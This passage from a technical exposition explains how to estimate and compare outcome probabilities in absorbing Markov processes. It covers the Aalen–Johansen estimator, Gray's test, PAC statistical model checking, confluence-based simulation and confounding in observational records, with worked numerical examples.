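The cumulative incidence of outcome $j$ is the probability $F_j(n)=\Pr(J=j,\ T\le n)$ that the process has ended in $j$ by step $n$. As $n$ grows, $F_j(n)$ rises to the final probability of $j$. The outcome condition therefore concerns only the limits of these curves, and the timing condition their sum over all outcomes, $\Pr(T\le n)$.

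The Aalen–Johansen estimator builds each curve step by step. Let $r_i$ be the number of runs still under observation at step $i$, and $d_{ij}$ the number of these that end in $j$ at that step. Let $\hat S(i-1)$ be the estimated probability of still running after step $i-1$. In the form that *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* gives, the estimate is

$$\hat F_j(n)=\sum_{i\le n}\hat S(i-1)\,\frac{d_{ij}}{r_i}.$$

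Each term is the estimated chance of reaching step $i$ times the observed share of runs that end in $j$ there. Suppose an analyst starts with ten runs and loses track of two after step 1 and one more after step 2.

| Step | Runs observed | End in $A$ | End in $B$ | $\hat S$ before the step | Added to $A$ | Added to $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
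| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The estimated final probabilities are 0.55 for $A$ and 0.45 for $B$. $A$ accounts for 4 of all 10 runs (0.40) and 4 of the 7 finished runs (0.57).

A common mistake is to treat runs that end in $B$ as if observation had stopped, and apply the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for a single type of ending. This gives $1-0.8\times0.8\times0.5=0.68$ for $A$. The same method gives 0.64 for $B$, so the two estimates add up to 1.32. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that such estimates describe an imaginary world in which the other outcomes do not exist.

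The Aalen–Johansen estimator requires the lost runs to have the same prospects as those still under observation. If patients stop attending because they feel better, the estimate for recovery is too low. The estimator also gives no estimates for times after the longest observation, so only longer follow-up can show the final level. If observation of every run in the $p$ and $q$ example stopped at step 11, the estimate for $A$ would be 0.343, the same as the raw share.

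### Tests that compare whole curves

Statisticians often use Gray's test to compare cumulative incidence between two groups. The test uses the rate at which runs end in $A$ among all runs that have not yet ended in $A$. As *Testing the treatment effect on competing causes of death* explains, this "risk set" includes runs that have already ended in a competing event. The test compares the two curves over the whole period, so it can reject equality when the groups differ only in timing.

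In the first two-speed example, "slow" is a tenth as likely as "fast" to end the process at each step. If every count equals its expected value, 500 of 1,000 completed runs of each policy end in $A$.

At step 1, 550 runs end in $A$, 500 of them fast. Half of the runs at risk were fast, so equal rates would have given 275 fast endings, 225 fewer than occurred. All 450 later endings in $A$ are slow. Equal rates would have made about 184 of them fast, because the 500 fast runs that ended in $B$ stay in the risk set. The fast group's net excess is therefore $225 - 184 = 41$, with a standard deviation of about 14. The test rejects equality with a p-value of about 0.005, although the final levels are identical.

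The log-rank test is no better for this purpose. According to *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints*, it compares the rates of one type of event while treating competing events as if observation had stopped. Under "fast" these rates are ten times as high for both $A$ and $B$. For the outcome condition, the analyst should instead apply an equivalence test to the difference in $\hat F_j$ between the policies at a late step, when few runs remain unfinished.

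### Estimating the whole model

The analyst can estimate every transition probability and study all policies at once instead of comparing them one by one. The standard method, described by Meggendorfer and colleagues, computes a confidence interval for each transition probability, dividing the permitted error probability among the intervals so that all of them are likely to be correct together. An algorithm then finds bounds on the outcome probabilities over all models that fit the intervals. The analyst can use these bounds in the earlier check for agreement within a tolerance, and the conclusion then holds with the chosen confidence. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) also covers expected rewards, such as the mean absorption time.

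Slow processes need more accurate estimates because, as shown earlier, the possible error in the outcome grows with the mean absorption time. Ortner (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, finds the same pattern for long-run averages in processes that never end. His error bound is proportional to the "diameter", the longest mean time that the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another. He also gives a two-state example in which the error is of that order.

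General bounds can be much too pessimistic, though. Suppose the analyst samples the action "slow" a million times in the 500-step example. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that does not depend on how small the probability is, gives the probability of moving to $A$ to within about 0.0014 with 95% confidence. Multiplying that error by 500 steps gives a possible error of 0.68 in the final probability, which is too large to be useful. But the sample contains about 2,000 exits, and the share of them that lead to $A$ gives the final probability to within about 0.022.

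Tighter confidence intervals help for the same reason. If an action never leads to $A$ in 10,000 samples, a two-sided 95% interval from Hoeffding's inequality has an upper limit of 0.0136 for the probability of reaching $A$. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, has an upper limit of only 0.00037. Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100 by improving the statistics and using the known structure of the model.

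### Transitions that never appear in the sample

A transition with an estimated probability of zero may still be possible. This matters most for end components, where a policy can keep the process forever. Suppose "wait" seems to leave the state unchanged but leads to $B$ with probability $10^{-9}$ each time. A decision-maker who always waits is then certain to end in $B$, while in the estimated model the process never ends.

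The analyst can rule out such transitions if they know which transitions are possible, even without knowing the probabilities. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, also handle the case where the analyst knows only a lower bound on the smallest positive transition probability. If that bound is 0.001, a given possible transition has less than a 5% chance of being missed in 3,000 samples of its action. Without a bound, no finite sample is enough to rule out an unseen transition. Ashok and colleagues report that their algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes, whereas earlier methods with comparable guarantees could take longer than the age of the universe for a handful of states.

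The same bound can shorten simulations of a single policy. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues monitor each run of a Markov chain and stop it once it has probably entered a set of states it can never leave, so a stuck run does not have to continue until a distant cutoff.

### Simulators that first check the choices

Some simulators can show that an unresolved choice has no effect on the result, without comparing samples. *Partial Order Methods for Statistical Model Checking and Simulation* (Bogdoll, Ferrer Fioriti and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to do this for systems whose parts run in parallel. If two independent parts are each ready to take a step, either order leads to the same state. At each choice, the simulator searches for one action it can take while safely ignoring the others.

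Hartmanns and Timmer use a different condition called confluence. Suppose an action moves the process from $s$ to $t$ with certainty and does not change any label relevant to the question. The action is confluent if every other action available in $s$ has a counterpart in $t$ that leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. The simulator can then take the confluent action and ignore the other actions in $s$.

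Their illustration is a case of delay-only control. From the initial state, action $b$ leads at once to a state labelled $r$ with probability $\tfrac23$ or $q$ with probability $\tfrac13$. Action $a$ leads first to an intermediate state, from which action $c$ gives the same probabilities. The method preserves the probability of eventually seeing $r$, so it treats the choice between $a$ and $b$ as spurious, even though $a$ takes one step longer. An analyst can therefore use a successful check to support the outcome condition, but must measure timing in the original model.

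The check can fail even when a choice doesn't affect the outcome probabilities. Confluence can't resolve a choice between two actions with random results, so it fails on "fast" and "slow" although they give the same outcome probabilities. One unresolved choice stops the whole analysis. The method also forbids endless cycles of confluent steps, because a simulator could otherwise repeat an action like "wait" forever and never take an exit.

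Hartmanns and Timmer tested the method on three protocols. In the first, cryptographers at a dinner table toss coins to find out whether one of them has paid, without revealing who. Checking for confluence showed that the order of their messages did not matter, while the partial-order method failed because each cryptographer also chooses which neighbour to contact first. But the confluence checks were slow. The simulation took 229 seconds with six cryptographers and timed out with seven, although ordinary model checking took only 80 seconds.

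The second was a model of Ethernet. Neither method worked on it at first, but confluence did after a small change to the model. In the third, computers wait random times before retrying a transmission. Both methods worked on this model, though confluence needed a similar change. The largest version took 34 seconds with confluence and 40 with the partial-order method, while the ordinary model checker ran out of memory. Each method handles some cases that the other doesn't, so Hartmanns and Timmer recommend trying both.

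### Records of past decisions

An analyst using a simulator chooses which actions to try, but in records someone else chose them, for reasons that may be related to the outcome. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of strong and weak patients, but its records don't include which patients are strong. Strong patients recover with probability 0.7 and weak ones with probability 0.3, whichever treatment they get. If doctors give a fast treatment to 80% of the strong patients and 20% of the weak ones, and a slow treatment to the rest, the recovery rates are 62% for the fast treatment and 38% for the slow one, even though the choice of treatment has no effect on recovery.

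The same bias can hide a real effect. If the slow treatment raised every patient's chance of recovery by 24 points, both treatments would have a recovery rate of 62% in the records. More data would not remove the bias in either case. Unless actions were assigned at random, the analyst has to assume that, given the recorded information, the choice of action did not depend on anything else that affects what happens next.

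The records must also contain every action of interest in every state where a policy might use it. If doctors never gave the slow treatment to patients over 80, the records can't support a claim about policies that give it to them.

When both assumptions hold and the past decisions followed a stationary rule that sometimes chose each action, one data set is enough for the residual test. The analyst groups the visits to each state by the action taken and compares how often the runs in each group ended in $A$. If the true rates are the same for all actions in every reachable state, the residuals for $A$ are zero. Visits within one run are not independent, so the analyst should treat each run as a single observation when calculating the error.

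To estimate the outcome under a different policy, the analyst can weight each run by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. This works badly for long delays. Suppose the records come from a decision-maker who chose "fast" or "slow" by a fair coin flip at each step of the two-speed example, and the analyst wants to evaluate "always slow". Each slow step doubles the run's weight, and the process continues after it with probability 0.9. Since $2\times0.9$ is greater than 1, the weighted estimate has infinite variance.

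Estimating the transition probabilities avoids this because it uses every slow step in the records, even those from short runs. Ten thousand slow steps contain about 1,000 exits, enough to estimate the final probability of $A$ to within about 0.03. But the recorded state must include everything that affects the next step. If waiting gradually changes a patient's prospects and the records omit how long each patient has waited, we can't reliably infer the effects of long waits from short ones.
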